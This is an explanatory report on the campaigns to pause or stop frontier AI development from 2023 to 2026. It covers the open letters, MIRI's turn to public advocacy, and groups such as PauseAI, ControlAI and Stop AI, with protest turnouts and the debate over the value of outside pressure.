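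The pause groups still depend on Tallinn's fund and on individual donors. PauseAI US was asking for donations in 2025, when it had more than 15 local groups and over 100 meetings with policymakers behind it. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more in 2026. One donor who publishes detailed reviews of AI safety groups thought nearly all advocacy charities, including PauseAI US, were short of money.

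Even the established lobbying groups spend far less than the industry. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI spent $2.99 million. Eleven large technology companies together spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying that year, although much of it probably concerned subjects other than AI. Redwood's $36.6 million grant was about 118 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025.

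## How the field turned to the public in 2023 and 2024

Money for advocacy was still scarce when the public suddenly became interested in AI. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023. Anyone with an internet connection could now try a system that wrote essays and did well on standardized tests, and warnings about machines smarter than people began to sound less like science fiction.

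The timing was awkward for the AI safety field because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the field's largest donors, had gone bankrupt earlier in November. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* thought the scandal had seriously damaged the standing of the field's most influential advocates with media and government, but that they still had enough credibility to work with.

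A few people had expected the attention. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was already expecting it in 2022, partly because well-connected guests at a rich person's party were growing anxious about AI. He cut back on technical work to write for wider audiences, and he held back one finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4.

Some people in the field had also begun to argue in public against building human-level AI. A MIRI staff member (2023) gave most of the credit for this to Kerry Vaughan, who started in the spring of 2022, months before Katja Grace published her case for slowing AI down. The staff member guessed that Grace's essay had influenced MIRI only as further evidence that people would listen. Others in the field remember a large change of strategy around the time the essay appeared, but it came out only weeks after ChatGPT, so it is hard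 to say which prompted the change.

### The call for a six-month pause

The first big public demand was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would oversee. Other AI work could continue. The letter also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and argued that this point had come.

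The letter got out on social media before the institute was ready, and some people maliciously added false names to it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the press reported the letter on 29 March, and by early May there were over 27,000. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Stuart Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Three researchers at DeepMind also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. DeepMind's founders had all signed the institute's 2015 letter, but it contained no demands on them.

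No company paused. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) lists what happened in the six months after the letter. Musk launched xAI four months after signing. Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Meta was reportedly preparing a model to match OpenAI's best, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to recognize images and speak. Not all of this would have broken the letter's terms, which covered only training models more powerful than GPT-4, but none of it suggests that the industry was slowing down.

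That September, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that many people were already anxious about AI but feared being called Luddites if they said so. He wanted to make it safe for them to ask whether AI should slow down. This explanation is convenient for him, since nobody met the letter's demand. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) describes a similar change in Anthony Aguirre, who organized the letter and now put his hopes in a British summit on AI safety.

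Still, Tegmark's account fits what followed better than the letter's own text does. Within six months, the US Senate had held hearings on AI's large-scale risks, the White House had summoned chief executives, and pollsters were finding widespread concern. GPT-4 had come out only about a week before the letter's date, so nobody can tell how much of this would have happened without the letter. Signatories disagreed about how much had been achieved. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), Bengio praised governments for their openness, while the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that there had been much talk and many photo opportunities but no new laws.

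Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organizers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. A pause might have held back his company, but insiders had feared this reaction for years. Other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what current models could do.

### "Shut it all down"

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He explained why in TIME on the day the press reported it. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. To prevent this, he wanted:

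- an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI
- a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model
- the tracking of every GPU sold
- a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

The ceiling would have to fall over time. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power, so a fixed limit would allow more and more capable models.

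Many readers remembered only the airstrikes. Within days, Yudkowsky clarified that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant that countries in the agreement should be ready to bomb such a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He argued that every law ultimately rests on force and that it is more honest to admit this. He conceded that attacking a country that had never signed the agreement would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

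*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to a question at a White House press briefing, according to Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter. Effective altruists who commented on it were divided. Some were delighted that it had come up at the White House. One was alarmed that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, and saw this as a reason to take the dangers of naive utilitarian reasoning more seriously. Gretta Duleba, who had helped edit the article and later ran MIRI's communications, called the wording about airstrikes a mistake, because nobody there had anticipated how people would take it.

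### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach and on 30 May published a 22-word statement calling for the danger of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that the organizers confirmed each signatory by email or in person, and that Meta's leaders had not signed.

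The statement contained no demand, so executives could sign it and still approve larger training runs. This also meant it could attract people who had ignored the March letter. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organizers mainly wanted to bring extinction "into the overton window", the range of ideas that people treat as acceptable in public debate. They did well by that measure, since politicians who would have risked sounding like cranks if they raised the subject before 2023 could now cite the heads of the three leading companies.

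### Why silence no longer seemed useful

For years, the prevailing view at MIRI had been that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite other people and speed up their work. Duleba wrote in late 2023 that many of her colleagues had changed their minds, because AI had already attracted so much money and attention that keeping quiet could not help. The old rule of keeping quiet had spread well beyond MIRI. One LessWrong user who was surprised by her comment had earlier declined to help with a popular book on AI safety for fear of spreading the idea of powerful AI.

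MIRI's staff had also mostly argued with people in technology, who were seldom persuaded, and had assumed that everyone else would be as hard to convince. After seven months of interviews and polling, Duleba reported that the general public was far more receptive than they had expected. This casts doubt on the earlier fear that ordinary people could not follow the argument, which hardly anyone had tested.

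Support from famous scientists also helped. MIRI thought Hinton's and Bengio's public statements were pivotal in getting other AI researchers to take extinction seriously. Most of their arguments were old, but they carried more weight coming from Hinton and Bengio. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, who had signed the March letter.

Faster progress changed the case for research as well. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that it could reasonably take 30 years or more to learn how to make superhuman AI safe. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. If both figures are right, safety research would finish at least 21 years too late, and a six-month pause would close about 2% of that gap. Someone who accepts the same forecast but expects alignment to take five years would expect the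 research to finish in time. People who broadly agreed about the danger could therefore want anything from more research grants to an indefinite ban.

### MIRI gives up on research as its main plan

MIRI went through all of these changes, and its shift is the best documented. By 2022 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, had lost hope in the lines of research they had once thought most promising and had found no others they believed in. They were open about their despair, and Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, said this had been hard on morale.

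In January 2024 Bourgon announced MIRI's new priorities. It would try to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and to that end it would explain the danger to a broad audience. It would continue some alignment research, but with less hope that the work could succeed unless governments gave it more time. It also started a team to study the technical side of AI regulation. The leaders did not think the plan was likely to work, but they thought it was more likely to work than any other plan they knew of.

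One staff member added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that MIRI's real advantage was in research. This person thought that over the next one to three years MIRI would probably achieve more by giving company leaders and government scientists stronger technical evidence than by hoping for substantial regulation. That was the field's older strategy, and the main argument against it was MIRI's own record.

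Most organizations would have needed a funder's approval for such a sharp change of strategy. MIRI had about $20 million in reserve, partly from large cryptocurrency donations in 2021, so it could make the change before asking donors. As a charity, it still faced the usual limits on lobbying. It advised groups such as the Center for AI Policy instead of building a large policy division.

### Asking for what it wanted

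In May 2024 Duleba set out MIRI's communications strategy, which was to try to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. As a less dramatic step, MIRI also asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI projects if they later decided to.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic by staying close to accepted opinion, building credibility, and not risking it by sounding strange. She gave three reasons for ignoring this advice. Many other organizations already worked that way, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI while saying something milder in public. Audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them. And she did not think a diluted message could produce a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown, because she believed officials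 would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the technology would kill them and their children.

Whether this was wise depends mostly on how much good a compromise would do. MIRI's leaders believed that anything less than a shutdown would end in extinction, so they had little to lose by refusing to bargain. Someone who thinks mandatory safety tests would cut the risk by a third has much more reason to worry that a blunt demand will make officials stop listening. Duleba accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations in the short term but hoped a reputation for honesty would be worth more later.

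The work went slowly at first. MIRI's communications team grew from two people to five in early 2024, but Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes false starts, a late website and disappointment among some staff at how little they had published. The staff agreed about the danger but disagreed about how to explain it to the public. Senior staff knew the many ways that clever people could misunderstand the argument, while the new writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary audiences and doubted that technical explanations would work. Duleba came to see this disagreement as a major obstacle. MIRI had worked on the problem for two decades but was only now studying how outsiders understood its argument. Duleba interviewed people who knew varying amounts about AI to find out which explanations they understood, and a colleague tried out services for testing messages quickly.

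### The 2025 book

Her strategy had included a short book for general readers and an online supplement for the finer points. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the race to build superhuman AI will end in human extinction unless people stop it. The book came out on 16 September 2025, and MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) already cited a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky.

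*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) sold well. The LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that it ranked seventh on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction. The publisher's description cites best-of-the-year lists in The New Yorker and The Guardian. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the book sober and highly readable. Its other endorsers were an unusual mix for a political cause, ranging from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist.

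Sales and endorsements show that people noticed the book, but not that they agreed with it. MIRI (2025) reported that mainstream coverage now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence and that its talks with policymakers were more productive than a year before, but it was appealing for donations and said it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. Some effective altruists were unconvinced by the appeal. One asked in the comments why a donor who cared about results should choose MIRI over other organizations.

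The public mood was also less favourable than the sales suggest. MIT Technology Review's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* described a movement on the defensive in late 2025, amid talk that AI was a financial bubble.

The fundraiser raised about $3.4 million, including matched donations, against a goal of $6 million. This was still the best result in the institute's history, and together with some large later gifts, it roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). By then MIRI had drafted a model international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and Bourgon had testified to Canada's House of Commons. In June 2026 MIRI announced a news channel called AI StopWatch.

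### Those who stayed quiet

Most of the field did not follow. In Jason Green-Lowe's 2025 count of US AI governance staff, researchers still far outnumbered advocates. Many of the people who did talk to officials asked for much less than they wanted. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe complained about this. Too many of the AI safety researchers, investors and politicians they had talked to said they would like AI progress to stop but thought this was infeasible, and so argued in public only for what seemed achievable. These people avoided outright lies but withheld their real opinions.

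This can be sensible for one adviser in a single meeting. But if everyone who wants a halt hides that view because a halt looks unpopular, it will keep looking unpopular.

The 2023 LessWrong discussion began with a related complaint, that the field had no plan ready for public attention after some 20 years of worrying. A few participants thought a plan would have been little use, because nobody knew in advance which policies to ask for or which objections to answer, and because it would have gone out of date every couple of years. But the organizer of a volunteer project that explains AI safety to newcomers wrote that the field had many more thinkers than doers, and that the thinkers had sometimes actively discouraged broad outreach. Another participant blamed condescension, arguing that most people already had a rough idea of the danger from the *Terminator* films, but experts found the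 comparison embarrassing and offered them 5,000-word blog posts instead.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had expected AI risk to go mainstream and had planned for it by talking privately with people who made important decisions. He thought those conversations had gone well. He had also assumed that the field's demands would grow gradually as more people agreed. He wrote that if he had known how suddenly the public would start listening, he would have wanted some "huge asks" ready.

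Even MIRI, which was now making a very large demand, would not organize the public to press for it. Duleba ruled out investing in protests and grassroots campaigns, though some of her colleagues joined protests in their own time. She did not think such work suited MIRI's strengths, and others had already begun it.

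## Pause campaigns: demands, tactics and size

Alistair Stewart organized the first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Only Joseph Miller joined him, according to Miller's account in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). By November 2026 Miller was running PauseAI UK, and about 1,000 people marched with it to Downing Street. Several other groups were campaigning by then too, and they disagreed about what to demand, whom to press and whether to break the law.

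### PauseAI and its American namesake

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The group does not expect any company or country to stop alone while others race, so it sees two ways to achieve a pause.

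The first is a treaty. A few countries would start negotiations and others would join, as they did with the bans on blinding lasers and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The second is the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that companies use to train AI, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of these three companies paused, the whole industry would have to pause.

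Both ideas are harder to carry out than they sound. Signatories gave up fairly little under the CFC and laser bans, because chemical companies could develop substitutes and no army depended on blinding lasers. Stopping the supply of new chips would not switch off the millions already in data centres, and China makes some AI chips of its own. Still, three companies are easier to find and pressure than every AI developer in the world.

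Miller described the British group's proposed treaty in *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026). An international AI Safety Agency would decide when it was safe to develop more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI, which would let countries that feared missing out on its benefits demand a share. PauseAI UK leaves the treaty text and enforcement details to other organizations, such as MIRI.

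PauseAI protests lawfully and rules out violence. The British group avoids party politics and tries to sound more measured than most activists, because it wants to attract people who have never campaigned before. Miller likes that the group's name states its demand, because this makes the demand harder to weaken.

PauseAI's national chapters belong to a federation, but PauseAI US is fully independent, with its own leaders and money. Outsiders often confuse PauseAI US with PauseAI. PauseAI US wants a global treaty against smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe, and it also asks for federal and state rules on frontier developers, according to *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*. A volunteer can therefore ask a state legislator for something achievable this year without giving up the demand for a treaty.

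### ControlAI and Stop AI

ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded in London in 2023, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its staff ask to meet as many lawmakers as they can, explain the risk of extinction, and invite them to support binding rules in public. More than 100 British parliamentarians had given their public support by the end of 2025. ControlAI also advertises, pays for polls and helps people write to their representatives. It assumes that many politicians have never heard the argument, so a plain briefing can change what they are willing to say. Its methods resemble the field's older inside strategy, but its demand is far larger and it makes its case in public.

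Activists including Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in the San Francisco area in 2024. They wanted governments to ban superintelligence permanently, because they did not believe anyone could ever prove that it would stay safe. The group commits itself to non-violence but not to obeying the law, and members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest.

Its members expected their sacrifices to attract attention that such a small group would not otherwise get. They also hoped to argue at their trials that they had broken a small law to prevent a much greater harm. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify in their case. This probably got more coverage than a dozen people with placards would have.

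### A pledge to stop if everyone else does

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office at the beginning of September 2025. He wanted the company to leave the AI race. A few days later the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, while Reichstadter continued for about a month.

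Trazzi had asked for less than Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if all the other major developers did the same. Neither strike won an agreement from its target company. But by the following February, Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle, as a PauseAI press release noted (PauseAI, 2026). Nothing shows that the hunger strike caused this.

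Trazzi then made a similar demand through street protests with Stop the AI Race, which held its first large march in San Francisco in March 2026. The demand fits Katja Grace's game, in which, across a wide range of risk levels, each side should hold back if it can be sure that the other will. A conditional pledge requires nothing of a chief executive until everyone has made it, and a company that refuses can no longer say that only its competitors are forcing it to race. But a pledge does not show whether the others are keeping their word, so a working pause would still need inspectors.

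The demand is also hard to chant. Transformer reported that one sign in March read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about the reasons OpenAI's board gave for firing Altman in 2023. A passer-by would have needed to know a lot of company history to understand it.

### "Freeze AI"

Irreplaceable is newer and comes from outside the AI safety field. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labour unions launched it in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Its partners include National Nurses United, the Women's March, Public Citizen and the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, as well as Stop the AI Race. The coalition wants to freeze AI development so that the public and Congress can decide on rules for it. Its reasons include jobs, surveillance,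 the climate and data centres as well as extinction.

Irreplaceable models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982 and credits them with making Washington and Moscow step back from the brink. The rally's size is well established, but the freeze never happened. The first treaty to eliminate a whole class of the superpowers' nuclear missiles came five years after the rally, and historians still argue about how much the movement contributed to it.

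The 1982 campaign also asked both superpowers to freeze together, with verification. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) describes Irreplaceable's demand as a national freeze. A national freeze that lasted longer than America's lead over China would face the race objection, which PauseAI tries to avoid by insisting on a worldwide pause.

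The groups also disagree about when a halt should end. PauseAI would lift it once AI was safe and under democratic control, Irreplaceable would lift it once the public had set the rules, and Stop AI would never lift it. They can still march together for now, but this disagreement would probably divide them if a halt were imposed.

### From a worried person to a changed vote

PauseAI UK spends little effort on persuading people that AI is dangerous. Miller relies on other organizations and, above all, on AI's own progress to do that. He pictures the amount of evidence people need before they start to worry as a bell curve. As AI improves, more people become worried, and the group's job is to find them and give them something useful to do.

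The first contact is usually something easy, such as searching for the group's name, taking a leaflet or coming along with a friend. Miller has found it much easier to get people to register for a talk than for a protest, so he holds the two close together and invites people who signed up for either one to the other. New supporters then get a list of tasks on an online platform, starting with small ones and building up to projects of their own. In cities with enough keen volunteers, PauseAI UK starts a local group.

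A few people go much further. Laiba Rehman told Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* that she put her astrophysics degree at Leicester on hold to work on AI safety, and that she cries about it "a few times a week." She has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped organize an emergency protest.

Most supporters do far less. In mid-2026, Miller counted about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. In September, tens of thousands of people signed up within days, according to Foot. If at least 20,000 signed up, at most 5% of them could have been among the 1,000 people who marched in November. The actual share was lower because some marchers had joined earlier.

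The next step is to get supporters to contact lawmakers. PauseAI US asks its local leaders for five to ten hours a week. Its invitation to *PauseCon US* planned four days in Washington in April 2026, where volunteers would learn to lobby and then meet their congressional offices. One participant was impressed by how persistently local organizers followed up with their representatives, according to a summary of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026). Following up matters because a first meeting often ends in only polite agreement.

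PauseAI US reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers, and over 5,000 calls and emails. Divided evenly among the 535 members of Congress, the calls and emails since the group began would come to about nine each. The meetings are probably more impressive, since few volunteer groups of this size get so many.

PauseAI UK also contacted far more politicians than it persuaded to act. Before a debate on AI safety in December 2025, the group sent a memo to every member of the 650-seat House of Commons. Miller believes that three MPs used the group's notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment that the group had proposed to a cybersecurity bill. A documentary screening in Parliament in October 2025 had attracted two MPs, one member of the House of Lords, and four or five staff.

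One of the group's ideas for the cybersecurity bill was to have novel AI-enabled cyberattacks reported to the AI Security Institute, a much more modest demand than a global pause. Miller regards such work as useful in itself and as a way to become credible with politicians. The group has also used politicians to put pressure on Google DeepMind. In August 2025, 63 of them signed the group's open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments.

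Even lawmakers who agree with PauseAI may not act. According to the organizers of its February 2026 conference in the European Parliament, the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont supported the group's position but asked for more public support. The organizers took this as proof that politicians need voters behind them. A politician may also ask for public support as a polite way to end a conversation, and campaigners can only find out which is true by building that support.

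### Two ways to win

Miller hopes that PauseAI UK can succeed in one of two ways. The first resembles the American sugar lobby, which gets its way because a small number of people care a great deal. The group would have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, and whenever an MP dealt with AI, 20 volunteers from the constituency would ask for a meeting and all attend. Having 20 volunteers for every MP would require 13,000 people. Counting anyone who gave five hours a month, Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 volunteers before AI transforms the world at about 20% with the staff and money he had, and 50% with ten staff.

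The second scenario is a mass movement in which protests keep doubling in size until a serious but survivable AI disaster shocks the public. PauseAI UK then calls a march, a million people come, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a pause.

A sympathetic reader estimated the chance of this at 0.5%. The reader gave a 50% chance that the protests would keep doubling, 10% that a disaster would come in time, and 10% that the government would respond. Miller objected to multiplying the last two, since a government is much more likely to act after a disaster than before one. He also put the chance of the disaster at 30%. If the government then had a 50% chance of responding, the overall estimate would be 7.5%, or 15 times as high. These are all guesses, but they show how much the plan depends on a disaster, which campaigners can't control and can only prepare for by building a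 group worth joining.

### Protests before 2026

PauseAI held its first public protest in May 2023, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels during an event on AI. The group and its allies announced protests in seven places in six countries for 21 October, and *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever* invited effective altruists to join and have drinks afterwards. The next protest was on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding its AI summit. PauseAI planned another round in eight cities for 13 May 2024.

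These protests were small for the number of countries they covered. By spring 2025, PauseAI UK had never drawn 50 people to a protest, even though PauseAI had more members in London than in any other city.

Far more people were willing to sign a statement than to protest, which takes more effort. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no time limit, and unlike the one-sentence statement on extinction, it made a demand.

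### The marches of 2026

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a group founded in late 2025, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google on 28 February 2026. PauseAI wanted chief executives to publicly support a pause. Pull the Plug instead calls, in its *About Us*, for citizens' assemblies whose decisions about AI would bind the government, and says it is not against AI.

Estimates of the turnout vary. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including the discussions afterwards. A volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". Miller said the figure of 300 was uncertain because the crowd had become too large for him to see everyone at once. He thought the two main groups had brought about equal numbers, so perhaps half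 of the marchers had come for a pause.

The March protest in San Francisco began at Anthropic's office. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a speaker estimated that around 150 people marched, while Transformer's reporter estimated between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

September was much busier. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown were widely reported. PauseAI UK protested at Downing Street on 15 September, and PauseAI held one of Germany's first such rallies in Berlin around the same time. On 17 September, Stop the AI Race gathered outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

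Irreplaceable's national walkout followed on 20 October, with rallies in about 50 cities and on college campuses. In Boston, organizers expected students from seven universities, including Harvard and MIT. KQED found about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every site had drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200, but one site is weak evidence of turnout at the others, and lunchtime rallies on campuses may have been much larger.

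The largest pause protest so far took place in London on 21 November. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, reports that nearly 1,000 people, most of them young, walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) also gives a figure of about 1,000. Neither article explains who counted. Mills takes the claim that it was PauseAI's largest rally from PauseAI, so the attendance figure may well have come from PauseAI too. The figure is plausible, but no police or independent count supports it.

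Two weeks later, on 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led the "March Against the Machines" along the same route, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asked for regulation and democratic oversight and did not mention a pause. It offered separate blocs for climate activists, trade unionists and students, among others. Mills reported hundreds of marchers. Kumar's (2026) Telugu report, *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, called the protest huge but gave no number.

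| Protest | Main demand | Turnout | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, first protest, 2023 | Pause | 2 | Miller, who was there |
| London, 28 February 2026 | Pause, and democratic control of AI | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Organizers and press; Pull the Plug for the 500 |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Pause if all companies agree | About 150 | A speaker at the march |
| San Francisco, 20 October 2026 | Freeze until there are rules | About 24 | KQED |
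| London, 21 November 2026 | Pause | About 1,000 | Unclear, possibly PauseAI |
| London, 5 December 2026 | Regulation and democratic control | Hundreds | Mills |

Miller had noticed by mid-2026 that his protests were doubling in size about every seven months, though he warned against taking the figure too seriously. At that rate, February's 300 protesters would have grown to about 720 by late November, so that month's march of 1,000 was ahead of the trend. Reaching a million would take ten more doublings, or until autumn 2032 at the same rate. Most people in the field expect the important decisions about superintelligence to be made well before then.

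### Why so few people march

About 1,000 people marched, although polls had suggested a much bigger movement. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reports that 60% of the British public supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans in a 2023 survey by ControlAI and YouGov. That would be more than 30 million adults.

The gap exists partly because people can favour a ban when a pollster asks and never think about it again. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. PauseAI also says that people underestimate how fast AI is improving and find it psychologically hard to take in how badly things could go.

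As a computer science student, Benjamin Schmidt, now one of PauseAI's leaders in Germany, convinced himself not to worry about superintelligence. He thought it was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they could not control, and that if someone did, other people would deal with it. All three beliefs are reassuring, and the last is enough to keep someone from campaigning even if they think the danger is real. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) reports that Schmidt later gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign.

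Even people who care seldom come unless they know someone else who is going. The speaker at the San Francisco march thought this was true of almost everyone there, despite all the leaflets, and compared recruiting marchers to getting friends to see your band at the local bar. Hundreds of people were relaxing in the nearby park that afternoon, far more than had marched. A movement that spreads through friendships can grow quickly once it reaches a union branch or a church, but people in AI safety were mostly friends with each other.

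Few people were also available to organize protests. Miller was busy in early 2025 and put much less time into that February's protest, which was smaller than the one before it. He has found that attendance always depends heavily on organizing effort. This makes the low numbers less discouraging for the campaigners, because they partly reflect a shortage of organizers rather than of willing marchers.

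Others blame the message. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that rich technologists' talk of extinction would not get hundreds of people to a protest. He expected jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to draw more people. A 2024 reply in *Why hasn't there been any significant AI protest* similarly predicted that protests by effective altruists alone would be pathetically small. But a broader message drives some people away. One person at the February march in London disliked its "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood and did not want to add to it, according to *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*.

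The autumn's numbers don't support McCoy very well. Irreplaceable had unions, a broad message and a national network, but its walkout drew only two dozen people to OpenAI. It was held on a Tuesday, when most people were at work, which made it harder to draw a crowd. The two London marches are a fairer comparison because both took place on a Saturday and followed the same route. The march that asked only for a pause seems to have been at least as large as the one that added climate, data centres and inequality. It also came after a September in which, as Miller told Foot, "suddenly the message clicks". A fortnight of alarming news brought in tens of thousands of names, after three years of leafleting had produced about 100 reliable supporters.

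## The dispute over outside pressure and broad alliances

Many people who think AI could cause human extinction oppose the pause campaigns, or support them only with serious doubts. When *Big Picture AI Safety* asked experts how to prevent a disaster, their answers centred on technical solutions, a safety mindset among researchers, sensible regulation and basic science. The two sides had their fullest public argument in September 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI.

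Scott Alexander noted in his review that nobody would defend the six-month pause in that spring's open letter, although many of the participants had signed it. Some wanted a complete stop, some wanted a pause only while governments set up a regulator, some wanted to delay a pause until AI was about to become dangerous, and others wanted no pause at all. David Manheim, who argued for international regulation, concluded that the participants differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. If he was right, evidence should be able to change some minds.

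### Elmore's case for pressure

Holly Elmore wrote the debate's main defence of campaigning. She was then an independent organizer, raising money for little more than her own salary.

She argued that public pressure helps insiders. A politician who hears from worried constituents can stand up to industry lobbyists and concede less in negotiations. Companies have little reason to make voluntary safety promises while the public trusts them, but more once they have a bad reputation to repair. Demanding a worldwide pause also makes milder proposals, such as a licensing system, look like reasonable compromises.

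Above all, Elmore wanted companies to have to prove AI safe before developing it further, instead of being free to continue until someone proved it dangerous.

She even welcomed the delays that critics of regulation often complain about. US law requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain projects in advance, which takes 3.4 years on average. Some experts in 2023 thought AI could threaten human survival within about five years, so a similar delay would have covered most of that time. Whether a delay would be beneficial depends on how much safer it would make AI and how many good uses of AI it would hold up.

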